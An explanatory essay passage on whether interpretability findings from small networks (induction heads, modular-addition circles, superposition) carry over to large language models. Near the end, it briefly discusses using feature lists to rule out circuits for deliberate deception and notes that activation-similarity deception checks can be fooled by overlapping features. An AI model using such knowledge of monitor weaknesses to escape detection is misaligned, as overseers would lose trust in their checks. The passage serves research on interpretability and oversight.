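Besides superposition, researchers have carried the idea of the induction head from small networks to large ones. An induction head is a part of an attention layer that continues a repeated sequence. Suppose a text mentions Zelda Marchetti and later mentions Zelda again, and that each name is one token. A head in an early layer adds a record of the previous token to each token's vector, so the vector at "Marchetti" contains a record of "Zelda". At the second "Zelda", a head in a later layer attends to positions with that record and raises the score of the token there, "Marchetti". The later head depends on the earlier one, so the mechanism needs at least two layers.

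In their 2021 framework paper, Elhage, Nanda and colleagues described induction heads in two-layer transformers without MLP layers. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) then followed 34 transformers through training, the largest with 13 billion parameters. In models with more than one layer, induction heads formed during a short period early in training, when the models also became much better at using earlier text to predict later text. Experiments showed that the heads caused much of this ability in small models without MLP layers, but the evidence for large models was mainly correlational.

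*Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (Yin and Steinhardt, 2025) later compared attention heads in 12 language models. When a prompt contained several worked examples of a task, the models, especially the larger ones, relied mainly on heads that carry a compact representation of the task, rather than on induction heads. Many of these heads had started out as induction heads earlier in training. Larger models thus have the induction heads found in two-layer models, but the two-layer models were a poor guide to how much larger models depend on them.

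These small models learned from ordinary text and predicted the next token, as large models do, whereas the 2022 superposition network never received any text. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls a system that stands in for another a surrogate model, and gives the fruit fly's role in human biology as an example. A two-layer language model is a surrogate of roughly this kind.

### Adding numbers on a circle

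In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023), Nanda, Chan and colleagues worked out how a one-layer transformer adds numbers modulo 113, where the count returns to 0 after 112. The network represented each number as angles on several circles and added the angles using identities such as cos(*a* + *b*) = cos *a* cos *b* − sin *a* sin *b*. Zhong, Liu and colleagues found in *The Clock and the Pizza* (2023) that even among small networks trained on this same task, some learn a different algorithm.

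The small network adds numbers as angles, which wrap around. Ordinary addition doesn't, so language models can't use this method unchanged. In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) reported that three models with 6 to 8 billion parameters represent numbers on a helix. The helix combines circles that repeat every 2, 5, 10 and 100 numbers with a straight line for size. The line is needed to distinguish 47 + 85 = 132 from 32, which has the same position on all four circles. They concluded that the models add two numbers by rotating the helix, much as the small network adds angles.

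In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) studied similar models and found many neurons that each respond to a simple pattern, such as an operand within a certain range, and raise the scores of answers that fit it. Together these neurons usually favour the right answer without carrying out a single procedure. The two accounts overlap, since the response of a neuron that detects sums ending in 2 repeats every 10 numbers, as one of the circles does. They still differ on whether the models have one general method. The circles carried over from the small network, but it is unclear how much of its algorithm did.

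### Tendencies and exact arrangements

In these cases, general tendencies have carried over better than exact details. Language models seem to share dimensions among rare features, but nobody has found the toy model's polytopes in them. Language models also represent numbers partly as angles, but they may not add them the way the small network does.

The toy model suggests why superposition may carry over to large models more reliably than exact geometry does. Storing two rare features in opposite directions, instead of dropping one, can cut the loss a hundredfold, whereas choosing a square antiprism over a cube cuts the interference error by only about a fifth. Realistic data will change all of these losses, but a much smaller change is enough to make the cube better than the antiprism than to make dropping a feature better than storing both. Small differences in loss also make it less certain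 that training will find the best arrangement. For some of their networks with neurons, Elhage and colleagues trained 1,000 copies and showed the one with the lowest loss.

Tendencies may seem to carry over more often than exact results because they are vaguer, so more findings are compatible with them. There are also exceptions to this pattern. The 2022 paper predicted that adversarial training would reduce superposition, but the training raised the number of effective features in some image classifiers. Induction heads are a fairly exact mechanism, and they did carry over. The months also form a circle in language models, as they do in the autoencoder that Prieto and colleagues trained on Wikipedia.

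Both exact successes came from small networks trained on real text, while the polytopes and the modular addition circuit came from artificial data. Prieto's experiment is the better evidence that realistic data matter, because it used the same equations as the 2022 network. It is weakened by the team's already knowing about the circles in language models when they designed it. They also found that weight decay strengthened the clusters, so the training settings matter as well as the data. The induction head result can't isolate the effect of data, because the small models with induction heads also shared their architecture and training objective with the large ones.

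### Inferring the internals of a stronger model

Anyone who studies a small model to learn about a stronger one should therefore ask which of the small model's assumptions a finding depends on, and change those assumptions one at a time. It also helps to test several sizes, as Olsson's team did, but a trend across small models can still mislead. Engineers can't find a ship's resistance by multiplying the resistance of a 1:100 model by 100, because the relation between the two is nonlinear. The toy model of Guo and colleagues has a similar problem, because its loss follows different rules below and above a critical width. If every model in a series were below that width, extrapolating from them would give the wrong loss for a model above it.

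Small models are better guides to a large model's tendencies than to its exact arrangement of features, which also limits what they can contribute to safety. Elhage and colleagues wanted to be able to list every feature in a model, because such a list would help to show that the model has no circuits for behaviours like deliberate deception. They stressed that such a claim must hold for all inputs, including ones unlike the training data. Knowing that a stronger model probably uses superposition doesn't provide this list or show that any particular feature is absent. It does give a good reason to distrust some simpler checks, such as measuring how similar a model's activations are to those from known examples of deception, since unrelated features can overlap.

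Three cases are also a very weak basis for a general rule. Even if all three had been complete successes, a method that works only 37% of the time would succeed in all three about 5% of the time. The cases are not a random sample, because researchers publish the small networks they manage to understand, and in large models they tend to look for mechanisms they already know. They are also not independent, since Nelson Elhage and Catherine Olsson worked on both superposition and induction heads.

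The rule that tendencies transfer better than exact arrangements comes from the same cases it describes, so it is still untested. A fair test would start with a mechanism that researchers have found in a small network but not yet looked for elsewhere. They would write down which parts they expect to find in a larger model and which they don't, then search equally hard for both.
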